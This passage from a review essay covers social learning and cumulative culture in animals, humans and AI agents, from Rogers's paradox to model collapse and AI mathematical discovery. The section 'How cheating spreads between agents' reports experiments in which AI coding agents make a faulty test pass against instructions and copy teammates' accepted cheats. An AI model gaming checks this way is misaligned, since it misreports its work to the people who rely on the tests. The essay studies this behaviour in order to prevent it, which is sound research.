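An agent scores about 0 if it ignores the expert. It scores ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75 if it follows the expert perfectly but gets lost when the expert leaves, and about 1 if it follows perfectly and remembers the route.

In a simple world that never became harder, the agent went through four stages. It first learned to move around, then to follow the expert, with *CT* rising to 0.75, and then to remember the route, with *CT* approaching 1. Finally, *CT* fell towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because it had learned to test possible orders for itself and no longer needed the expert. Agents that had not first learned to follow never learned to experiment. When the worlds grew steadily harder, the agent did not reach the last stage and continued to rely on copying.

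The fully trained agent could also learn from recordings of a person playing, which it had never encountered in training. Its *CT* reached 0.85 in open worlds with four spheres. In tests of recall, the expert left after 900 steps, and the agent kept performing well for several times that long, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps each. With six spheres on a complicated route, it could follow the expert but could not remember the route after the expert left.

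The researchers also borrowed a test from animal studies, in which half the subjects see one solution to a problem and half see another. Both directions round a circuit earn the same points, so an agent that merely became more active near an expert should choose either. In 1,000 trials, every correct circuit the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown. This is strong evidence that the agent had learned the route from the expert, but it doesn't show whether the agent remembered the order of the spheres or just a path over the ground. The researchers could have tested this by moving the spheres when the expert left. Another limitation is that all the human recordings came from one member of the team.

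Bhoopchand and colleagues tested whether copying could be a cognitive gadget, and their results support Heyes's claim that general reward learning can produce it. Their agent also needed a built-in bias towards tracking other agents, much as infants in Heyes's account need to find people rewarding. But the researchers did not offer the agent as a model of how children develop, and they designed a world in which copying was unusually rewarding.

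### Matching another body's movements

To imitate, a learner has to turn the sight of someone else's movement into a movement of its own. Researchers call this the correspondence problem. A child who copies a wave sees the other person's palm but the back of their own hand, and a child who copies a frown cannot see their own face. The problem is harder for a robot with two fingers that watches a person with five, because none of the robot's movements exactly match what it sees.

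A learner could acquire the mapping by seeing and making the same movement at the same time, as a baby does when a parent copies its smile. The learner could also avoid much of the problem by emulating. A robot that knows the goal is an open jar can look for any movement of its own hand that opens the jar, but it will then lose whatever was important about the method.

GoalCycle3D contains only a mild version of the problem. The agent must work out which of its own movements will take it where the expert went, but the two have similar bodies and the task needs no fine control. The agent copies the sequence of places the expert visits rather than the expert's body movements, so it does not imitate in the psychologists' strict sense. Its success therefore provides little evidence about whether the same training would let a robot learn to tie a knot by watching.

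### Copying without reading minds

Gweon and colleagues want machines that reason about a teacher's beliefs and intentions. Such reasoning takes a lot of computation. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) tested how well a learner can do without it. They simulated learners searching for rewards in a maze of 100 squares. An expert was present for ten episodes, and the learner was alone for ten more.

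Some learners used decision biasing. They chose actions with the probabilities

π = (1 − ω)π_own + ωπ_social,

where π_own is the learner's own policy, π_social always moves towards the expert, and ω sets how strongly the learner follows. Others used value shaping. Whenever they saw the expert take action *a* on square *s*, they added a fixed bonus κ to their own estimate of that action's value:

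*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + κ.

Neither method accounted for what the expert wanted or knew. The researchers combined each method with two kinds of reinforcement learning. Model-free learners store only how well actions have turned out, while model-based learners also learn where each action leads and use this to plan.

Value-shaping learners matched the expert while it was present and continued to do well after it left. The performance of model-free learners that had only followed the expert fell sharply after it left, to below that of learners that had never had an expert, because they had learned little about what to do away from its path. Followers that built a map eventually did best, because copying had taken them to useful parts of the maze and they could then plan for themselves. Their maps also resembled the expert's more closely than did those of model-based learners that had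 explored alone. When the researchers swapped two rewards or changed the starting squares, the model-based learners recovered.

A learner can therefore acquire flexible knowledge from someone without inferring what that person thinks, if it makes good use of the experiences that copying brings. But Keßler and colleagues did not compare their learners with ones that infer goals, and they never changed the maze's walls. Value shaping also assumes that the learner already recognises the expert's action as one of its own, so the correspondence problem does not arise. And a learner that only boosts the actions it sees cannot learn from what a teacher leaves out, as children do when an expert shows them just one function of a toy.

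### What faithful copying preserves

Faithful copying preserves methods that the learner does not understand. Children can't see germs, so a child who kept only the steps with a visible effect would stop washing their hands before eating. Heyes points out that the child must copy the method accurately and then keep using it when their own experience gives them no reason to. She sees little evidence that imitation by itself protects a habit in this way. A wish to be like others, or a belief that this is the proper way, could protect it, so the social motives behind over-imitation may be useful even when the copied action is not.

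An agent that copies this faithfully also retains the expert's mistakes. When the expert in GoalCycle3D showed a wrong route and left, the agent kept following that route and losing points. The experts it trained with had almost always been right, so it had never needed to learn when to ignore one. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training agents with a mixture of experts, including some who are clumsy or have different goals, so that the agents learn when to rely on an expert and when to explore alone.

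The harm a copied mistake does depends on what the learner copies. In Taylor-Davies's simulations, a forager that copied someone's wrong choice suffered only on that occasion. A forager that updated its beliefs from others' judgements could carry an error into later decisions, and in simple environments with poor perception it did worse than one that learned alone. But changing what a learner values or believes also allowed some of Keßler and colleagues' learners to manage without their expert. An engineer who wants a machine to learn more from each demonstration must therefore choose more carefully who gives it.

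Reward learning of the kind Schultner and colleagues describe could teach a machine whom to trust, but only if the machine gets feedback on whether the advice was good. For practices like hand-washing, that feedback comes late or never. A learner can still judge an informant by what the informant says or does about things the learner can check. Children do this when they give a lower rating to a teacher who leaves out functions of a toy they already know.

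## When copying helps a population and how knowledge accumulates

A learner can copy only an answer that somebody has already found. If everyone copies, nobody looks for new answers, and the old ones stop working as the world changes. The anthropologist Alan Rogers used a simple model to show that natural selection can make copying so common that a population gains nothing from it.

### Rogers's paradox

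Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined a species called the snerdwump. Some snerdwumps learn alone, and others copy a random member of the previous generation. Suppose correct behaviour is worth 1 and incorrect behaviour is worth nothing. Learning alone always succeeds but uses up 0.2, so a lone learner gets 0.8. Copying uses up nothing, but in each generation there is a 10 per cent chance that the world changes and the old behaviour stops working.

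Let *p* be the share of snerdwumps that copy and *q* the chance that a copier is right. With probability 1 − *p*, a copier picks a lone learner, who was certainly right. With probability *p*, it picks another copier, who was right with probability *q*. The behaviour still works if the world has not changed since, so

*q* = 0.9 × [(1 − *p*) + *pq*],

which rearranges to

*q* = 0.9(1 − *p*)/(1 − 0.9*p*).

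Rogers set up the payoffs slightly differently but arrived at the same formula. It gives these values:

| Share that copies | Value to a copier | Value to a lone learner | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 33% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 56% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| All | 0 | | 0 |

The first copiers do better than lone learners, so they leave more offspring and copying spreads. As it spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose information is older. Copying stops spreading when *q* has fallen to 0.8, at *p* = 0.56. The population average is then also 0.8, the same as if nobody copied. The population would do slightly better if only a third copied, but any lone learner would then gain by switching to copying, so selection keeps increasing the share of copiers.

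Researchers call this result Rogers's paradox because it contradicts the usual assumption that culture evolved by making people better off. Making copying easier does not remove the paradox, since that only raises the share of copiers. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* reports that dividing the population into age groups does not remove it either. The paper cites a theoretical result that culture raises average fitness only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. Rogers concluded that if culture benefits us, the reason must be something his model leaves out.

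### Checking a copy

A snerdwump that copies never finds out whether the behaviour works until it is too late to change. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a strategy that avoids this problem. The learner copies first, checks the result, and learns alone only if the copy fails. If checking is free and perfect and everyone does it, the whole previous generation ended up with the right behaviour, so a copy works 90 per cent of the time. The average is

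0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98.

Someone in this population who copied without checking would get only 0.9, so selection favours the check.

Checking usually takes some effort, however. If that effort reduces each checker's result by *k*, a population of checkers averages 0.98 − *k*, which is better than learning alone if *k* is below 0.18. But an individual who skips the check still gets 0.9, so checking benefits that individual only if *k* is below 0.08. When *k* is between 0.08 and 0.18, the population would benefit from checking, yet unchecked copying can spread because individuals who skip the check benefit from the checks that others make.

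A check can also miss errors. Suppose it is free again but catches only a fraction *d* of the copies that fail. The share of the population that ends up right settles at

*x* = *d*/(0.1 + 0.9*d*),

and the average value is *x* − 0.2*d*(1 − 0.9*x*). A check that catches half the failures still gives 0.89. One that catches fewer than about 31 per cent leaves the population worse off than if everyone had learned alone, because the errors it misses pass to the next generation.

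Enquist and colleagues used a more general model, in which individual learning can fail and copying can be inaccurate. They found that critical social learning remains stable unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very often, or social learning carries a much larger fitness penalty than individual learning.

Copying followed by a check helps most when a solution is hard to find but easy to test. In *Social learning solves the problem of narrow-peaked search landscapes*, Acerbi, Tennie and Mesoudi (2016) asked 80 students to design a virtual arrowhead by adjusting its height, width, thickness and shape. Each simulated hunt gave a score of up to about 1,000. In the easier version, designs near a good one also scored fairly well, so students could improve step by step. In the harder version, most designs scored the same, and only those very close to a good one scored higher.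 The researchers compare this to tying a Windsor knot, where getting nine steps out of ten right still doesn't produce a usable knot.

On the last hunt of a season, students who worked alone scored 119 points less in the harder version than in the easier one. For students who could also copy one of five demonstrators, the gap was only 50 points, and most of it disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the demonstrators' own scores. In either version, students could test a copied design in one hunt. But the researchers had programmed the demonstrators so that one always found the best design, so the experiment shows that copying a discovery helps, but not how discoveries are made.

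Selection produces too much copying in Rogers's model, but people in experiments often copy too little. In *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*, Mesoudi, Chang and colleagues (2015) gave the arrowhead task to 292 students. The odds of copying were about twice as high for students in mainland China as for British students. Students in Hong Kong and recent Chinese immigrants to Britain copied about as often as the British. People therefore seem to at least partly learn how much to copy, whereas Rogers assumed that they inherit it.

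### Learning from an AI that learned from people

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added an AI to a simulation of this kind. The simulation had 1,000 agents and a world with a 1 per cent chance of changing at each step. An agent could learn alone, which worked about 63 per cent of the time after allowing for a penalty, copy another agent, or copy the AI without penalty. The AI learned from everyone at once, so its chance of being right matched the population's average.

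The population ended up no better adapted than when its members could only learn alone. The result did not change when the researchers made copying other agents take more effort or made it less reliable, which made the AI more attractive by comparison. Withholding the AI whenever learning alone was more likely to succeed did not help either, although agents then used the AI much less.

What did help was critical social learning. An agent that checks the AI's answer and learns alone if the answer is wrong succeeds with probability

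1 − (1 − *P*_AI)(1 − *P*_alone).

If the AI is right 60 per cent of the time and learning alone works 63 per cent of the time, the combination works 85 per cent of the time. The combination raised the average at all three rates of change the researchers tried, though less when the world changed very fast. The formula assumes that people recognise every wrong answer, which is optimistic, as Collins and colleagues cite evidence that people may believe a model's output when it is wrong.

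They also let the AI learn from the world directly. The whole population improved when the AI could do this reliably and with little effort, but it got worse when the AI often reached wrong conclusions and people didn't check its answers.

In another version of the simulation, relying on the AI weakened people's ability to learn. Each time an agent copied the AI, its chance of succeeding alone fell by a tenth, so ten uses would leave 35 per cent of the original ability. The population then did worse than a population of critical learners whose ability did not decline. When agents could also learn from people, which carried a larger penalty, they gradually switched to people and the average stayed high. The simulation shows what such a loss would do if it happened, but the researchers chose its size and did not measure it in real users.

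### How improvements build up

In Rogers's model, a behaviour is either right or wrong, so nobody can improve on a correct one. But human technology does improve over generations, and this process, called cumulative culture, works somewhat like natural selection. People vary what they have learned, keep some of the variations, and pass those on accurately enough that the next generation can build on them.

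Small differences in copying accuracy have large effects. If a method has 20 essential steps and a learner copies each one correctly 95 per cent of the time, only 36 per cent of learners get the whole method right. At 99 per cent accuracy, 82 per cent do, but after five generations without correction only 37 per cent of chains of learners still have the complete method. A group that loses its methods this fast must keep rediscovering them and has little chance to improve them. Children's tendency to copy even useless steps, described in the last section, would reduce such losses.

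Having several people to learn from also helps. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment in which people learned tasks such as tying complex knots. Groups improved much more over generations when each newcomer could watch five people than when each could watch only one. If one teacher forgets a step, the newcomer may still learn it from another.

In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) tested how selection preserves a method that is difficult to learn. They asked 3,450 people to put six images into a hidden order. Participants chose two images at a time, and the images swapped places if they were in the wrong order. Participants earned more if their strategy used fewer comparisons. They passed their solutions on through 12 generations in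 20 separate populations.

Some participants discovered sorting algorithms that computer scientists already knew. The best algorithms were rare and hard to pass on. They survived when learners could choose whom to learn from, but populations without that choice often lost them and settled on less efficient methods that were simpler and easier to teach. Keeping a good method therefore required learners who could pick it out from easier alternatives, as well as someone to discover and demonstrate it.

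People may not need to understand why a technology works to improve it. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), people in successive generations tried to make a wheel roll faster. The wheels improved, but participants' understanding of the physics did not. Passing on theories did not noticeably speed up progress, and because the theories were usually too simple, they discouraged learners from exploring. Participants could select better wheels without a correct theory because they could measure each wheel's speed directly.

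### Iterated learning and model collapse

Sometimes information passes along a chain of learners who don't compare it with anything outside the chain. Psychologists study this process, called iterated learning, by teaching someone a small invented language in which random labels stand for pictures. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* explains that each later person is taught whatever the previous person remembered.

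The language gradually comes to reflect the learners' biases. This is easiest to see with ideal Bayesian learners. Suppose each one receives some examples *d*, picks a language *h* with probability P(*h* | *d*), and produces examples for the next learner. If the languages already occur in proportion to the learners' prior P(*h*), the next learner picks language *h*′ with probability

Σ P(*h*) P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*′ | *d*) = P(*h*′),

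where the sum covers all languages and all sets of examples. The distribution no longer changes once it matches the prior, and under fairly general conditions it moves towards the prior from any starting point. The original language then has no influence on the result. This can be useful, because a language that reuses the same part for "red" in every label is easier to learn than one with unrelated labels. But if the learners share a bias towards something false, the chain will move towards that instead.

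A language model trained on an earlier model's output is a learner in a similar chain. Repeating this can narrow what the models produce, an effect that AI researchers call model collapse. Suppose a phrase makes up 1 per cent of a model's sentences, and its successor trains on 100 of them. The chance that the phrase is missing from the sample is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37 per cent.

If the successor simply reproduces the frequencies it has seen, a missing phrase never returns. More generally, let *H* be the chance that two sentences picked at random are different. When each model trains only on *n* sentences from the one before, the expected value after *t* generations is

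*H*ₜ = *H*₀(1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ.

After 100 generations, 37 per cent of the original variety remains if *n* is 100, and 90 per cent if *n* is 1,000. Real training sets are far larger, so sampling alone would reduce variety slowly.

Variety disappears much faster if developers favour a model's most likely answers. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between any two answers. If a model would otherwise give one answer 10 per cent of the time and its rival 90 per cent, the rarer answer falls to 1.2 per cent in one generation and about 0.015 per cent in the next. Adding fresh human text can bring back lost answers. Filtering out incorrect answers stops errors from accumulating, but it doesn't restore a correct answer that the models no longer produce.

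### Populations of language models

Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, built a group of four small language models, with one to four billion parameters each, that checked one another's work before training on it. In each round, the models separately solved generated mathematics problems. A solution was accepted only if every model except the one that wrote it judged it correct. The models then ranked the accepted solutions by qualities such as clarity, and the best entered a shared memory. After 1,024 solutions had accumulated, each model trained on them.

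Across four tests, the models' average scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points. They were also 2.9 to 6.5 points higher than scores from the best method in which a model learned only from its own solutions. Zhuang then removed parts of the system to see which mattered.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 54.8% |
| Without shared memory | 49.6% |
| Without ranking for quality | 47.8% |
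| Without training on the solutions | 45.5% |
| Original models | 41.5% |
| Without peer checking | 37.8% |

Without peer checking, the models ended up worse than they started. This is good evidence that passing on solutions can do harm when nothing filters out the errors.

The checkers were small models that made mistakes, so the system depended on their making different ones. If three checkers each approve a wrong answer 30 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will approve it only 2.7 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent if they always make the same mistakes. Consistent with this, a mixed group improved faster than groups of similarly sized models. Zhuang warns that training on shared solutions can make the models more alike, which would gradually weaken the check. Mathematics is also a favourable case because its answers are clearly right or wrong.

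Models can also pass on conventions that they have invented. In *GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), two agents had to treat a fictional alien. One could see the symptoms and act, while the other knew the treatments. Each character they sent used up one second. When they had only 150 seconds and could discuss their methods between rounds, agents built on GPT 5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 often developed codes that a person could not read. In one, "@L12gA" meant sounding a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting on the left. The codes had reusable parts, so agents could often understand combinations they had never seen.

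After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced the agent that treated the alien. The newcomer had seen the messages and actions from up to ten earlier rounds, but none of the discussions in which the first pair had agreed on the code. Newcomers who had seen more rounds did better, and they asked about symbols they did not understand, with messages such as "P7?". Some codes were much easier to learn than others. One pair of GPT 5.4 agents succeeded in 84.8 per cent of rounds, and the rate rose to 97 per cent with a newcomer. For one Opus 4.7 pair, it fell from 93.9 to 54.5 per cent. Llama-3.3-70B, a weaker model that never invented a code of its own, learned some that Sonnet had invented.

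Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that language models already have the basic ingredients of cumulative culture. Their agents varied their codes and passed them on, but the researchers replaced only one agent, once, so the experiment does not show codes improving from one generation to the next.

Cumulative progress also depends on who shares what. Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, searched automatically for good sharing rules. They simulated ten agents playing a version of Little Alchemy 2, a game with 720 elements to discover, in which players combine elements to make new ones, such as water and fire to make steam. Agents could share memories of successful and failed combinations, but each could take in only 20 memories per step. An agent could use an element that another had discovered for only one step, unless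 it made the element itself.

A language model wrote sharing rules as short programs. The simulation scored each rule by how many elements the group found in 150 steps, and the model then revised the better rules. Each of five searches ran for 200 rounds. Groups using the best rule found 37 per cent more elements than groups using the best of the standard methods, which included sharing at random and sharing within a fixed network.

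The successful rules took account of what each agent knew. Several sent recipes to agents that had one of the ingredients but not the result. One reported failed combinations to agents that had both ingredients and might have wasted a turn trying them. Some kept groups apart early on so that they explored different things, then let them share. To test whether the content mattered, Colas and colleagues kept the timing and number of messages the same but sent randomly chosen memories. The average number of discoveries under the best rules fell from 88 to 67, about the same as with no sharing.

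The rules also worked for larger and smaller groups, for agents run by a language model, and for altered versions of the game, with gains of 12 to 49 per cent. But they require a central program that has access to each agent's full knowledge, and nobody has yet tried them on groups of people. The game also makes results easy to check, because a combination either produces something or does not.

### How cheating spreads between agents

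Agents that learn from each other's accepted work will also learn any errors that pass the check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this problem with 20,111 AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the measure of success. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

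Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling the teams that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record but not the sentence.

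Agents cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work. In the experiment where Vaid checked for direct copying, all the agents that cheated had written their own code, so they had copied the idea without its details, much as a chimpanzee does when it emulates.

Agents were much more likely to copy a cheat when a label said it was acceptable. In one experiment, they copied an accepted cheat 96 per cent of the time, and 68 per cent of the time when a further line said an audit had reversed the decision. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Agents therefore seem to have taken both permission and a method from the record. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but agents whose honest solutions keep failing can still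 see a method that works.

The habit of cheating carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39 per cent cheated, so most of the effect did not pass through the notes.

Vaid also placed one permanent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent. This comparison is weaker evidence than the earlier ones because Vaid placed only the one cheater and did not otherwise control which agents had a cheating neighbour. On a second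 problem, none of the agents cheated, so the spread also depended on the task.

Warnings worked best when they came before the record labelled a cheat as accepted. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one already labelled as accepted. Cheating also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

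These experiments give strong evidence that accepted cheats can spread, but they reveal little about how often this happens in ordinary work. Every problem contained a test that honest code could not pass, and in most of the experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that agents cannot see and therefore cannot easily target, but the experiments did not try this.

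A rough calculation shows how good a check has to be. Suppose six agents see each piece of work that passes the check, and each copies it with probability 0.4. Each piece that passes is then copied 2.4 times on average. Errors die out only if fewer than 1/2.4, or 42 per cent, of the wrong pieces pass, and good ideas spread only if more than 42 per cent of the correct pieces do. A very strict check can therefore stop progress, as a lax one can. Vaid's faulty test was worse than either, since it accepted cheats and rejected correct code. The calculation assumes that other agents never see work that fails the check, so marking a cheat as rejected but leaving it in the record is not enough.

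## Whether language models only pass on human culture

In Collins and colleagues' simulation, much depended on whether the AI could learn from the world or only from people. Real language models learn mostly from human writing. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that these models can do little more than pass that writing on.

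Some researchers compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), Shalizi explains that people pass on every technology, but a cultural technology changes how they pass things on. He thinks worrying that language models will become uncontrollable makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library catalogues. A social technology condenses what many people know into something others can use. A market price, for example, reflects the knowledge of millions of buyers and sellers but leaves out most of the detail. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter draws on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

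The argument that models aren't agents starts from their training, which fits them to patterns in human text. Training doesn't compare that text with the world, so Farrell and colleagues say that models have no conception of truth and falsity, and that more data and computing power won't give them one. They accept that an artificial system could in principle find out what is true, since brains do, but in 2025 they judged all such systems to be very far from human abilities.

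This view draws on a distinction from developmental psychology between passing on what others know and finding out what is true. A child who hears that a drawer is locked can tell a friend without knowing whether it is, and can find out by pulling the handle. Human culture needs both abilities, and Gopnik thinks children are especially good at discovery because they have a long period of exploration. Farrell's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (2025) describes the difficulty for language models as an "inverse problem", in which they would have to work out the structure of a new and changing world from the data it produces, but they have only text about it.

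### Choosing unusual tools

In 2023 Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik compared people and models on both abilities. They named a goal that usually requires a particular tool, such as drawing a circle with a compass, and offered three other objects. For the circle, these were a ruler, which goes with a compass but can't draw a circle, a round-bottomed teapot, which seems unrelated but can serve as a template, and a stove, which is no use.

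People scored 84.9 per cent and GPT-4 scored 83.3 at picking the object that goes best with the usual tool. GPT-4 fell further behind when the task was to pick the object that would do the job. Adults scored 95.7 per cent on that task, children 85.2, GPT-4 75.9 and GPT-3.5 58.9. Yiu and her co-authors concluded that learning from text may not be enough to innovate with tools.

Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, dispute this reading. GPT-4 scored 9.3 points below the children, but the children scored 10.5 points below the adults, and nobody concluded that children can't innovate. Gjerde and colleagues wrote a harder test of 20 questions, each with two tempting wrong answers. For hammering in a nail, for example, the options included a screwdriver, a saw and the correct answer, a saucepan. They also tried nine options instead of four, and pictures instead of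 words.

| | Four options | Nine options | Four pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.2% | 79.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 71.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o, assessing each object first | 86.0% | | 83.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 65.3% | 47.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 35.3% | |

With four options, GPT-4o did not differ significantly from adults when it assessed each object before choosing. GPT-3.5 recognised that a swimming cap keeps water out but not that an upturned one could carry water, whereas GPT-4o recognised that it could. To cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, 80 per cent of people chose a ruler, but both models usually chose a peeler, perhaps because text rarely mentions that a ruler is thin and hard enough to cut soft food. This failure fits the view that handling objects teaches things that reading does not, but it is one question out of 20.

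Choosing a tool from a list is also much easier than thinking of one. *Lomekwi* (2026) points out that most tests of tool use supply the tools, and cites evidence that children become able to invent a tool years after they can use an equivalent one that someone has shown them. Yiu and her co-authors' test therefore shows only that children can recognise an unusual solution, whereas the argument claims that they can innovate.

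### Finding out what causes what

Psychologists test causal learning with a "blicket detector", a machine that switches on when the right objects, called blickets, are placed on it. One blicket is enough under an "any" rule, while an "all" rule requires every blicket to be there. Preschool children readily infer an "all" rule when the evidence supports it, whereas adults who only watch tend to assume an "any" rule. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 2025 experiment found the same bias in language-model agents. This is what one would expect if models absorb the habits of the adults who wrote their training text.

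Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let adults and six models run their own tests on four objects. There are 16 possible sets of blickets and two rules, which makes 32 hypotheses. A test whose result leaves *N*ₜ of the previous *N*ₜ₋₁ hypotheses standing provides

log₂(*N*ₜ₋₁/*N*ₜ) bits

of information. Identifying one hypothesis among 32 takes five bits, so no plan can guarantee an answer in fewer than five tests. The share of attempts that found both the right objects and the right rule was:

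| | "All" rule | "Any" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 4% | 46% |

Samiei and colleagues stress that the models lag behind the top human performers on "all" rules. But they defined the top performers as the people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and its successful attempts at the "all" rule took slightly fewer tests, 10.4 against 11.2. The top adults needed only 8.5 tests, however, and GPT-5's 24 attempts at each rule covered only six arrangements of objects.

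Another result supports Gopnik's emphasis on learning from one's own actions. Some adults proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests. Under the "all" rule, only 12 per cent of them identified the right objects, compared with 69 per cent of those who saw the results of their own tests and 45 per cent of those who only watched. So discovery seems to depend on connecting each action with its result. GPT-5 could evidently make that connection within a single session. The study included no children, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 would match a four-year-old who explores freely.

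### The position in 2026

The cultural-technology view changed little as models improved. Farrell and Shalizi restated it in *AI as social technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They describe language models as "no more than coarse-grainings", or simplified summaries, of their training text. Later processing makes the models more natural to talk to and able to carry out more complex tasks. Farrell and Shalizi add that the models are also no less than this, and call it astonishing that anyone can now manipulate a whole body of culture in ordinary language. They focus on language models and deliberately leave out scientific uses of AI, such as predicting how proteins fold.

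Gopnik's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, in The Humanist Review (2026), uses the stories of a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. In a talk described by the John Templeton Foundation, she explained that the travellers claim to make the soup from stones alone, but the villagers supply the vegetables and chicken, much as millions of people supply the text and ratings behind a model. She said that four-year-olds are very good at thinking of something new and that large models are "terrible" at it. Asked what would change her mind, she described a system that explored the external world by itself and revised its beliefs based on what it found.

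### How training can go beyond imitation

The main technical objection is that developers no longer train models only to imitate. A model trained only to predict text does best when it gives each continuation the same probability that people would write it, including mistakes. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a program tests whether the model's answer is right, and a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not anyone has written it before.

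Developers often combine this reward with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the original gives answer *y* a probability P₀(*y*), the ideal result of such training is

P(*y*) ∝ P₀(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β),

where *r*(*y*) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the model answers correctly 96 per cent of the time.

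The starting point still matters, because a model can't get a reward for an answer it never produces. If its chance of success is one in a million, 1,000 attempts have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of including a success. But a long argument can be new even if every step is familiar, and methods learned on easier problems can help a model solve harder ones, so this limit doesn't show that reinforcement learning merely brings out what was already in the human text. The Decoder reports that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to develop the general-purpose model that solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

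### New mathematics

Olympiad problems have known answers, so open problems are a better test of discovery. Even with open problems, people can easily mistake retrieval for discovery. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the backlash in October 2025 after OpenAI staff promoted mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5. The model had found solutions that mathematicians had already published, as one would expect a very good library catalogue to do.

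The results of 2026 are different. In February, researchers posed ten problems, called First Proof, whose answers mathematicians had found but never published, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*. In *First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI judged at least five of its model's ten attempts likely to be correct. It had at first thought another was likely correct too, but that one turned out to be wrong. Later in the year, a general-purpose model resolved what eWeek's headline calls an 80-year-old problem, Paul Erdős's question about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

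In August, an internal version of GPT-6 Astra produced ten new results in fields from group theory to lattice cryptography. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the computing needed to find them cost roughly $2,000. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote each argument in a form that the proof-checking program Lean can verify.

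In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three preprints a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them, which is a low success rate but a very large number of discoveries.

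In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists already had a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of links, but it relied on random choices. Whether a method could be that fast without them had been an open question for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three researchers credited the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, and checked, simplified and clarified the work themselves.

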